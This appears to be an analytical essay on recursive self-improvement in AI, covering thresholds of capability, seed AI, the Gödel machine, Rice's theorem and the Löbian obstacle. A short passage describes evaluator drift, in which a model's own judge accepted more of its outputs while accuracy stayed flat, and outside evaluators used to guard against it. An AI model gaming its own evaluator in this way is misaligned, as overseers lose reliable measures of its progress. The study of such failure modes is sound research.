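# Recursive self-improvement: how hard it is, and how much intelligence a program needs to improve its own code

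## What it means for a program to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself, or builds a better successor, and each gain increases the system's ability to make further gains. The idea dates from the 1960s and was for decades mostly a subject for philosophers and theorists of computation, but it has since become a practical matter. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading AI companies now report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Much of the disagreement about RSI is about how far AI has to go from writing most of the code to doing those things.

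### What there is to change

Source code is the text of a program, the instructions that a computer carries out. All of a conventional program's behaviour comes from that text, so a program that edited its own source code well would become a better program. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large neural network that learned to predict text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The source code that runs the network is short, and you can learn almost nothing about the model's abilities by reading it. The old picture of a program that rewrites its own code therefore fits today's systems rather badly, because most of their ability is in the weights, which nobody can edit line by line.

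Systems that do practical work usually surround the model with a scaffold, the ordinary code that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such an agent as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at time $t$ and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold. The survey defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that results from the agent's own activity, which excludes anything the model picks up during one task and then loses.

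The pair leaves out the things that produced it, which an improving system could also work on. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, the targets are:

- The scaffold. Ren and colleagues describe changes here as fast and easy to undo, and a better set of tools can alter what an agent achieves even though the model stays the same.
- The weights. Further training changes the model's behaviour everywhere, takes longer and uses far more computing power.
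- The training method, meaning the algorithms, data and settings that turn computing power into weights. An improvement here can benefit every later model.
- The chips, and the factories and data centres behind them.
- A whole successor, which is a new model trained from the beginning, perhaps with a new method on new hardware.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This seems too strict as a definition, because a system that improved only its training method, and got better at doing so each time, would already be improving itself recursively. Bentley's point is stronger as a guess about where the process would stall, since software on fixed hardware may eventually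 run out of easy gains.

### Learning, self-modification and recursion

Many programs get better with experience without recursively improving themselves. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved as it played, but Ren and colleagues class it as an advanced learning system rather than RSI because its learning algorithm never changed. In most machine learning today, training likewise changes the weights but not the rule engineers wrote for updating them. Automated machine learning goes a little further by searching for good training settings, but Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that the system it finds for one problem doesn't carry over to the next.

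A program that does modify itself may still fall short. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, sort the possible changes by what they affect. A system can correct its current answer. It can change something that lasts, such as its weights, memory or tools. It can change its improver, the procedure that proposes changes. Or it can change its evaluator, which is whatever decides whether a change is an improvement: a test suite, a benchmark, a proof or a person. Recursion needs a better improver, and permission to edit the improver doesn't guarantee one. (With language models the categories run together somewhat. The same model often does the tasks and proposes the changes, so better weights may bring a better improver along with them.)

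*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a useful distinction between structural and effective recursion, drawn by Duan and colleagues, researchers in China. Recursion is structural when a change that the system made and kept controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when that change produces better successors, on a comparable budget and under independent assessment. Effective recursion is the interesting kind, and it is much harder to show.

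To show that an agent's improver has itself gotten better, an experimenter can run what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Suppose an agent has been through five rounds. The experimenter gives the improvers from rounds one and five the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the two successors on tasks that weren't used in development. If the later improver produces the better successor, the improver itself has gotten better. A rising benchmark score can't establish this, because the score would also rise if a fixed improver kept searching or if one run did well by chance.

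Few researchers run the test. Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 give the earlier and later improvers identical starting systems and matched budgets. The term is also used more loosely now. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who build software agents apply it to loops that improve prompts, tools or other material outside the model while the model itself stays frozen. That work may be good engineering, but it mostly leaves open whether the improvement is recursive.

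### Who closes the loop

Every round of improvement has four steps: setting the goal, proposing a change, testing it, and deciding whether to keep it. A person can do any of these steps, and the phrase "the AI improved itself" doesn't specify which ones a person did.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, is the classic case of a self-improving program. It represented its own heuristics (its rules of thumb for solving problems) as data, so it could generate, alter and test them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-modifying learners, argued early on that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, Lenat, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive heuristics by hand. Ren and colleagues repeat this criticism in their survey, which Schmidhuber co-authored. Der Spiegel (2026) described a broadly similar division of labour in the summer of 2026, in which people still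 chose which part of the code an AI should improve and then checked what it wrote.

If a program's evaluator can approve changes to itself, its standard could drift towards one that is easy to satisfy. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy, measured against hidden answers, stayed the same. To guard against drift, Zhou and colleagues put a second evaluator outside the system, where the improvement procedure can't read it, train on it or modify it. A loop with no outside check would be the most autonomous kind, but its own measurements of progress would be the least trustworthy.

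Sources differ on whether RSI requires people to leave the loop entirely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* associates "full" recursive self-improvement with systems that can fully build their own successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats RSI as a feedback process that can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, and reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a whole research system, in which the loop can be largely closed with many people still in it, provided that they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. The broader usage is better for thinking about speed, because the feedback operates whether or not people take part in it.

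*The Last AI Built by Humans* offers a five-level scale for the range in between. The preprint, by Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, went online on 10 September 2026 and hasn't passed peer review. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels. At the lowest level, engineers design the improvement procedures and the AI carries them out. At the next, the AI chooses how to upgrade itself. Further up, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after release. At the fifth level, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. Improvements count only if they outlast a single task and successor systems inherit them.

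The scale tracks who does the work, not how much the system achieves. EURISKO edited its own problem-solving methods, which sounds a lot like the fifth level, but it needed Lenat to throw out the bad edits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead grades systems on evidence, from an adjustment within one task up to a controlled demonstration that the revised improver works better. It records human involvement separately, so a system could rank high on one scale and low on the other. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be a clear "last" model that humans built.

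### Two starting points: Good and seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

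The first half of this is close to true by definition, since Good defined the machine as able to design machines. (One might quibble that he compared it with any single person, whereas large organizations build AI.) The explosion doesn't follow so easily. We can't infer from a machine's ability to design a better one how much better it would be, what resources it would take, or how long the sequence would continue. J. Storrs Hall makes a related point about a weaker case, in which humans can eventually build an AI equal to a human. That AI could then build another at the same level, but it doesn't logically follow that either the human or the AI can improve without limit.

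Good's argument also assumes a machine that already outdoes everyone, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started with a much less capable one. He coined the term "seed AI" for what LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, probably starting from minimal intelligence and reaching or passing the human level after many rounds. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more. He thought even the seed would be complex, because it would need the right set of subsystems working together from the outset, even if the result was at first what he called a "complete but imbecilic mind". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also credits him with the stricter sense of RSI, in which self-improvement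 has to increase the capacity to improve, not just performance on tasks.

Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed differ enormously in intelligence. Self-improvement could start early if an imbecilic program can do it, but it starts late if the program must first match the people who made it. The true threshold depends a good deal on how much a system has to understand about software before its changes help more than they hurt.

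### Measuring understanding by length

Understanding is awkward to measure, and one proposal is to measure it by compression: describing something in fewer bits without losing what it says or does. The theory behind this is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it,

$$K_U(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\},$$

where $x$ is the object, $U$ is a fixed computer or programming language, and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits. Switching languages changes the answer by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$.

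The 20-character Python program `print("7" * 1000000)` prints the digit 7 a million times. A million digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die almost certainly need about 415,000 bytes, even when packed as tightly as possible, because each digit carries about 3.32 bits of information. There are far fewer short programs than long sequences, so fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits.

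The digits of pi show why people connect compression with understanding. A million of them look random, and an ordinary file compressor can do little more than pack them tightly. Yet a program of a few lines can compute them all, and finding that program requires recognizing the digits as pi. Perhaps, then, a system that can drastically shrink a piece of software without changing what it does has understood the software. However, no general procedure can compute $K$, the length of the shortest program, for every object. The program a compressor finds gives only an upper limit on that length.

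### Three questions that come apart

The starting threshold is the lowest level of ability at which a system can keep making changes to itself that are, on balance, improvements. Recursive self-improvement raises three questions: how high this threshold is, whether success at compressing programs measures the understanding such changes require, and how far progress would accelerate once the process began. Answering one doesn't answer the others, though people often argue as if it did.

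A system that has crossed the threshold can still make smaller gains each round. The Alignment Forum's entry on RSI contrasts an agent that gains steadily with one that improves its ability to improve, and says the second will make exponentially larger gains at each step. That holds only if further improvements don't get harder to find. Suppose a recursive system gains 5 points in its first round and its improver gets 10% better every round, but the problems also get harder, so that the same effort yields a gain smaller by a factor of 1.2 each time. Each gain is then 1.1/1.2 of the one before, or about 92%, and the total never passes 60 points. With a fixed improver, the total would never pass 30, so recursion doubles the eventual total.

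Progress can also accelerate without any system reaching the threshold. If AI tools help human researchers work faster, capabilities may improve faster too, even if the tools would make their own code worse when changing it without human help. Evidence of faster progress inside an AI company therefore doesn't establish that any system there could continue the work without people.

How well a system compresses software is only loosely tied to whether it can improve itself. Trial and error can improve a program without representing how the program works, so a system that compresses software badly might still cross the threshold for self-improvement. Compressing software well might not be enough, because the system could still be bad at guessing which changes are worth testing. Even with a perfect measure of understanding, we would not know how much understanding a system needs to cross the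 threshold, or how quickly it would improve after that.

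## Must the improver understand software as well as its makers?

An intuitive argument puts the starting threshold very high, at about the level of the people who build AI:

1. Highly skilled people built the system.
2. Improving a system takes at least as much skill as building it took.
3. The system has less skill than the people who built it.
4. So the system can't improve itself.

If this argument is right, people have to do all the work until they have built a machine that is roughly their equal, and Yudkowsky's imbecilic seed would make no progress. The first premise is clearly true and the third has been true of nearly every program ever written, so whether the argument holds depends almost entirely on the second.

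Examples from animals make the second premise look plausible. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that chimpanzees learn a great deal but would never create even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they worked on it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, adds that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. People may be in the same position, since we have access to our own source code, DNA, but still don't know how it produces our intelligence. Yampolskiy guesses that recursive self-improvement needs roughly human intelligence, though he doesn't rule out that less would do and worries that even human intelligence might not be enough.

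### The Catch 22

In a stronger version of the argument, the improver must be more capable than its makers, because they have presumably made all the improvements they could find. The first step then requires a superhuman machine, which is what the process was supposed to produce. Yampolskiy describes this as a kind of "Catch 22" and credits it to Hall's *Engineering Utopia*, a talk on the workshop programme of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008.

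Hall's complaint seems to have been about hard takeoffs, in which an AI rises very quickly to far beyond human intelligence. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) quotes him as saying that "many of the more commonly seen scenarios for overnight hard takeoff are circular", because they seem to assume superhuman abilities at the start. A slower process could start from ordinary abilities without circularity. In his 2007 paper, Hall argued that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, a high but not superhuman threshold.

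Teams constantly release improved versions of their own software without becoming more intelligent in between. They usually stop work on a version because they run out of time or money, with a long list of improvements they already know how to make. If every improvement took more ability than the makers of the current version had, as the Catch 22 implies, no team could improve its own software.

Yampolskiy sketches a purely logical version of the argument, but it relies on an ambiguity in the word "can't". If a program that can't solve some problem could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would count as part of its solution. The program could then have solved the problem all along, which is a contradiction. However, someone who can't read French today may be able to read it in two years, after learning it, and this involves no contradiction. A program's abilities do include,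 in a sense, whatever its successors could do, if it has unlimited time and can rebuild itself. But self-improvement is meant to let a program solve problems faster and with fewer resources than before, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar problem for machines that build machines. Organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and some of their descendants have become far more complex. This contradicts the argument that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. According to that argument, a builder seems to need a complete description of the machine it builds, plus the equipment to read and follow it, so the builder should be the more complicated of the two.

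Von Neumann concluded in the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), quoted by Yampolskiy, that there is "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, the process can become explosive, with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. According to Hall, the search for machines that could get past this "complexity barrier" led von Neumann to study self-replication.

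Von Neumann's design for a machine above the critical size has a constructor, which can build anything from a suitable description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. Suppose the machine holds a description of itself. The constructor builds a second machine from the description, and the copier duplicates the description and gives the duplicate to the second machine, which is then a complete copy of the first. If the description also specifies an extra part, the second machine will have a part that the first lacked.

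Von Neumann's critical size is a real threshold, but it concerns how much machinery a constructor needs, not how much it understands. The constructor follows its instructions without representing what any extra part is for. Ordinary computers are already well above the critical size, since a program of a few lines can print its own source code with something added. Von Neumann's argument therefore supports the idea of a threshold, but not the claim that an improver needs its makers' skill. It also doesn't explain where useful extra parts would come from.

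### Improvement without the makers' understanding

Evolution produced the human brain without any understanding of brains or anything else, so improving something does not always require understanding it. Improvement requires a source of variation, a test that favours the better variants, and a way for them to be inherited.

Evolution's success is a little surprising. Hall notes that a more complex structure can vary in more ways, so the search should have stalled at single-celled life. He infers that evolution has some way of narrowing the search as complexity grows, and he thinks programmers could probably adapt it. But evolution also had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. An improver that understands nothing needs a huge number of trials. Understanding reduces that number, so how much of it an improver needs depends on how much time and computation each trial takes.

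The second premise also treats improvement as a single task of fixed difficulty. It's hard to design a database from scratch, but it isn't hard to notice that a program reads the same file a thousand times and make it read the file once. Junior programmers routinely fix bugs in systems they couldn't have designed. A weak AI could also make easy improvements, and some of them might help it make harder ones. *New report*, an online summary of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), says that Good's ultraintelligent machine is sufficient for an intelligence explosion but far more intelligent than necessary, and that the actual minimum is very uncertain.

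A weak system doesn't have to begin alone, either. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains his term "crossover", the point at which the AI does much of the work of improving itself. Before then, people do most of it. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in 2008 that a newly built AI would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself without its programmers. So even defenders of seed AI thought that a very weak system would need people's help to keep improving, though it could contribute early and take over later.

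The argument's third premise compares the system's overall skill with that of its makers, when only skill at improving AI matters. A program could be excellent at that and poor at most other things. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence*, the researcher Eric Drexler distinguishes general learning from universal competence and describes AI systems as diverse products that provide diverse services. One of those services could be AI research. In 2007, when automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI, Hall instead predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". This looks like a bad prediction now that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code.

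Skill at software may not be very narrow, though. According to Hall, Lou Steinberg thought automatic programming had failed because a specification much simpler than the program it describes leaves a lot out, and filling in the rest can take arbitrary knowledge of the world. "Build a booking system for a dentist" is a short request, but carrying it out requires knowing about appointments, cancellations and dentists. Making code run faster without changing its output requires much less knowledge of the world. Some of the work of improving an AI is like that, but deciding what a better AI should be able to do takes broader knowledge.

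Hall had another reason for thinking a new AI needn't match its makers at everything. According to The Daily Omnivore, he suggested it would do better to specialize in what it did best and buy its other components on the market, where products keep improving anyway. Such an AI would need to be good at one part of the work and able to use what others had made.

Finally, many copies of an AI can try to improve it. As Anna Salamon (2011) notes, once developers have built an AI, they can copy it up to the limit of the available hardware, and they can edit and test variants quickly. If each attempt at self-improvement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and five thousand have a chance of more than 99%.

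But copies of one program may all make the same mistake. Their attempts then aren't independent, and the calculation is too optimistic. Hall thinks a scientific community outdoes its members because people with different biases try different approaches, and a thousand copies don't automatically provide that variety. If the chance of success is zero, as it presumably is for chimpanzees trying to build an AI, extra copies and speed don't help. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 would take off.

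### Why a weak start might stall

A system that begins with the easy improvements may get stuck when they run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds (the numbers are illustrative). The Daily Omnivore explains the problem for compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form computers can run. An optimized compiler runs faster, but it finds only the optimizations that the previous version would have found.

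History fits this worry fairly well. Hall says that AI researchers had tried for half a century to make programs that improved themselves without limit, and that every attempt had stalled at a disappointing level. Some people in the field concluded that the whole idea was a mistake, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall didn't go that far, and I think he was right, since the failures all involved systems far less capable than those people might build later.

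Gains from self-improvement have to run out eventually. Muehlhauser (2012), in a reply to critics that he wrote with Salamon, says that an intelligence explosion only requires the gains to last until the program vastly outperforms humans. The concern for the starting threshold is that a weak system could run out of improvements it is able to make while it is still far below the human level.

Most of a neural network's ability is in weights that nobody designed. Training selected these weights because they scored well, and they aren't divided into labelled parts. Experts can explain only fragments of what happens inside a large model, so a system much weaker than those experts has little chance of finding flaws in its own weights by inspecting them.

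The people who make AI models don't understand the weights, yet they keep producing better models by changing the training method, the data or the scaffold and measuring the results. An improver therefore needs surprisingly little understanding of the weights to match its makers. But the makers also have a good sense of which experiments are worth running, and an improver would find that hard to do without. Testing an idea about training can take a great deal of computing power, and an improver with poor judgement will waste most of it.

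Yampolskiy raises the possibility that a program able to analyse itself completely at the start might lose this ability as it improved, because understanding a more complex system might take exponentially more intelligence. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The obstacle matters only if improving a system requires understanding it completely, and neither evolution nor the makers of neural networks have had that understanding.

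### Chollet and Yudkowsky on surroundings

All of this assumes that the ability to improve AI belongs to an individual mind or program. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed that in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would not do well at the bottom of the sea. In his view, most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that earlier generations made, and designing a mind as intelligent as a person's is work for civilization as a whole, beyond any single person. He thought a program that upgraded only its own "brain" would therefore soon be limited by its surroundings.

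Yudkowsky replied later that year that chimpanzees share our planet and have achieved nothing comparable, so the brain must account for much of the difference. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within days surpassed what people had learned over centuries. Hall had made a similar point about chimpanzees, whose genes are almost the same as ours. He thought our ancestors must have crossed some mental threshold.

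The chimpanzee comparison shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference in the same surroundings, but not that the brain would be enough without them. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules give a program a perfect simulation to practise in and an undisputed winner at the end of every game. Making code run faster is somewhat like Go in these respects, but choosing a promising line of research is not.

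If Chollet is right about people, part of the skill in the second premise lies outside the makers' heads, in their colleagues, their computers and the published literature. This raises the threshold for an isolated program. It may lower the threshold for a language model working inside an AI company, since the model has learned from a large share of what people have written and can use the company's code and tools.

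### Chalmers's extension premise

A high threshold wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement if people could build a system that was already above it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that they probably could. His argument depends on an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can readily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, but ordinary reproduction isn't, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. If people make a human-level AI by an extendible method, they can improve the method to make an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves.

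That AI could then take over the design work. Suppose it is the best AI people can design, and it is better at designing AI than they are. It can then design an AI better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. This avoids the Catch 22 because people themselves take the first step past the human level.

The argument needs more than a slight advantage at the start. Yampolskiy points out that it assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design further AIs. If that thesis is false, the gains could shrink from one system to the next until the sequence levelled off. Chalmers also considers the possibility that the abilities we want to increase don't rise with the ability to design better software. And if people stopped where they did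 because they lacked computing power, a slightly better designer with the same computers might not get much further.

Salamon's condition is that the AI be better at AI design than the team of programmers that brought it to that point. Outperforming a typical engineer may not be enough, because a large laboratory can do things that none of its members could do alone. *Why AI may not foom* argues that even an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers combined might progress only at their pace and take decades to double its own intelligence.

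The extension premise describes one way self-improvement could start, and less capable systems might start in other ways. Chalmers allows that the sequence could begin below the human level if some less intelligent system could improve itself, though he doesn't think it obvious that any such system exists.

### Predicting, proposing and recognizing

Much of the disagreement comes from using "understanding" for several abilities. At least three matter to an improver: predicting what code does, proposing a good edit, and recognizing that an edit was good.

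Predicting means working out a program's behaviour, or the effect of a change, without running it. There are mathematical limits on how far any analysis of code can go. People are fairly bad at predicting complicated programs, so they run them and look at the result. A machine can do the same when a test takes little time and computing power, but prediction becomes much more valuable when each test means training a large model.

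Proposing means coming up with changes that have a decent chance of helping. Evolution is very bad at this because mutations are random, and it succeeds through the number of its attempts. A person can be good at proposing changes without being especially good at predicting their effects. Experienced engineers often sense what will work without being able to fully explain why, and they still need to test their ideas.

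Some improvements are easy to recognize. You can check whether a sorting program has become faster by timing it and making sure its output is still in order. General intelligence is much harder to judge. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and says nobody has solved the problem of testing for intelligence above the tester's own. He also worries about bugs that do no visible harm at first. A test won't catch them, so they could accumulate over many generations until the system broke down or began to misjudge its own successors.

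These abilities can make up for one another to some extent. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 edits to itself, of which 20 would each raise its score by 1 point and 980 would each lower it by half a point. If it accepts them all, it loses 470 points. If it uses a test that passes 90% of the good edits and 5% of the bad ones, it gains 18 points and loses 24.5, so it still gets worse. If the test passes only 1% of the bad edits, the loss falls to 4.9 points and the system's score rises by about 13 points overall.

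A second system might propose five times as many good edits, 100 in every 1,000. If its test passes 90% of the good edits but also 30% of the bad ones, it gains 90 points and loses 135. The second system is therefore below the starting threshold, even though it has much better ideas about software than the first system, whose strict test keeps it above the threshold.

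## What mathematics allows a program to do to itself

A program could improve itself even if nearly all the edits it proposed were bad, as long as it occasionally proposed a good one and its test never passed a bad one. No benchmark is that reliable, but a mathematical proof comes close. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives a complete design that uses proof as the test. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Gödel's work also led to theorems about what programs and proofs can't do, and some people have concluded from such theorems that recursive self-improvement is impossible.

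### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is an ordinary, possibly mediocre, problem solver that interacts with the outside world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, the statements it takes as given. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what its initial code is, and how the environment may respond to its actions (possibly only as a range of probabilities). They also define a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's future success and accounts for how much computation it uses. Like von Neumann's machine, a Gödel machine can contain a complete description of itself without circularity.

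The search works like this:

1. The searcher runs a proof technique, a small program that writes out a proof line by line. Each line has to be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines, so an invalid proof can't appear.
2. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite, which would replace some or all of the machine's code.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" about this rewrite:

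$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t) > u(\text{keep searching at time } t).$$

4. If it is, and time $t$ hasn't passed, the machine runs the rewrite. Otherwise the search continues.

A rewrite can change anything in the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can even change the utility function, but only if the machine proves that the new function is better by the standards of the old one.

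The proofs can be simple. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite will save more time than it takes to make, without calculating the utility of making it or of leaving the code alone.

Given unlimited time, the machine could start improving itself with very little understanding of software, because its searcher goes through proof techniques systematically and would eventually reach the useful ones. But people have to supply some of the understanding in advance by writing the axioms.

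### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. He means that switching to the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is that searching further includes all the rewrites the searcher would find later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false and the machine couldn't have proved it. The same comparison covers all the later changes that a rewrite makes possible, so the machine doesn't need a separate procedure for improving the way it improves.

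This guarantee is narrower than the word "optimal" suggests, because it compares the rewrite with what the same machine would otherwise have done, not with the best possible program. It also depends on the axioms, since a valid proof from false assumptions about the world can justify a harmful rewrite. And higher utility doesn't have to mean more intelligence. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever. In such an environment, a Gödel machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

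The machine also has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks that without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about how people work, since people who build neural networks adopt changes that did well in tests without proving anything about them.

Nobody runs a Gödel machine at scale, mainly because the search takes too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If the language has $k$ possible instructions and the right technique is $l$ instructions long, the search can take about $k^l$ times as many steps as the technique needs by itself. With 64 instructions and a technique 50 instructions long, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the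 Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$ steps.

Theorists still describe such a search as having the optimal order of complexity, because the slowdown factor stays the same however hard the problem is. Earlier designs in this family had fixed search procedures, and Schmidhuber says their slowdown factors were typically far more than $10^{1000}$. He points out that a Gödel machine can replace its slow searcher. But it has to use the slow searcher to find the first replacement. He ends by asking which useful theorems people should add to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Adding them would mean putting in more human understanding by hand.

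Ten years after the proposal, an implementation was still "ongoing work", according to *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Yampolskiy describes the approach as theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible. Applying the approach to a language model would pose another problem, since nobody knows how to write a formula for being a good assistant, or axioms that describe its users.

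### Rice's theorem

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is better than the current one. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, in which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program plays legal chess. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that first runs $M$ and then plays legal chess. If $M$ eventually stops, the new program plays chess, but if $M$ runs forever, the new program never makes a move. The checker could therefore determine whether $M$ stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for "solves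 more problems than I do" in place of "plays legal chess".

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, sees Rice's theorem as an obstacle to any system that improves itself by searching through arbitrary programs, since it would have to test each one for intelligence. He adds that programs written with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers correctly for every possible program. It still allows a checker that sometimes gives no answer, proofs about particular programs, and tests with a time limit. For example, anyone can find out whether a program makes a legal move within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the theorem's infinite range of cases hardly matters to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

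Schubert (1974) notes in *Iterated limiting recursion* that most nontrivial problems of program minimization are unsolvable. So, just as no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, no general method can take any program and return the shortest one that does the same thing.

Yampolskiy also argues that a program that tried to simulate itself completely would need all its memory for the model and have none left to record the result. Adding memory wouldn't help, because the program would have to simulate that too. This prevents a program from fully predicting its own behaviour, but it seldom needs to do so to improve itself. It can read its code without running it, prove something about one subroutine, or run a modified copy on a second computer.

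### The Löbian obstacle

A program that requires proof has a more specific problem when its successor will also act on proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses this problem with a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. The agent has a default policy and a "suggester", a clever but not fully trusted component. The suggester can propose another action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes the agent's axioms can see that it will do at least as well as its default policy.

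Now suppose the proposed action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same kind. The first agent knows that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof, but doesn't know what the successor will prove. It therefore needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If $T$ is the first agent's set of axioms and $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ means that the successor's axioms $T'$ prove the statement $\varphi$, then $T$ has to prove

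$$\Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every relevant $\varphi$.

If both agents use the same axioms, which is the natural choice, those axioms can't prove the principle without being inconsistent. For the false statement $0 = 1$, the principle amounts to a claim that the axioms never prove a contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general: if the axioms prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" for a statement $\varphi$, they already prove $\varphi$ itself. An agent with the principle could therefore prove that any action, even a terrible one, was at least as good as the successor's default. Without the principle, it can't justify creating even an obviously safe successor by this route. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

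Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button eventually. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later, so there is no harm in waiting. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. Yampolskiy lists it beside Löb's theorem as another obstacle to RSI, but the limit on trust that follows from Löb's theorem prevents the paradox. An agent that reasons from standard mathematical axioms can't trust its successor, so it presses the button itself.

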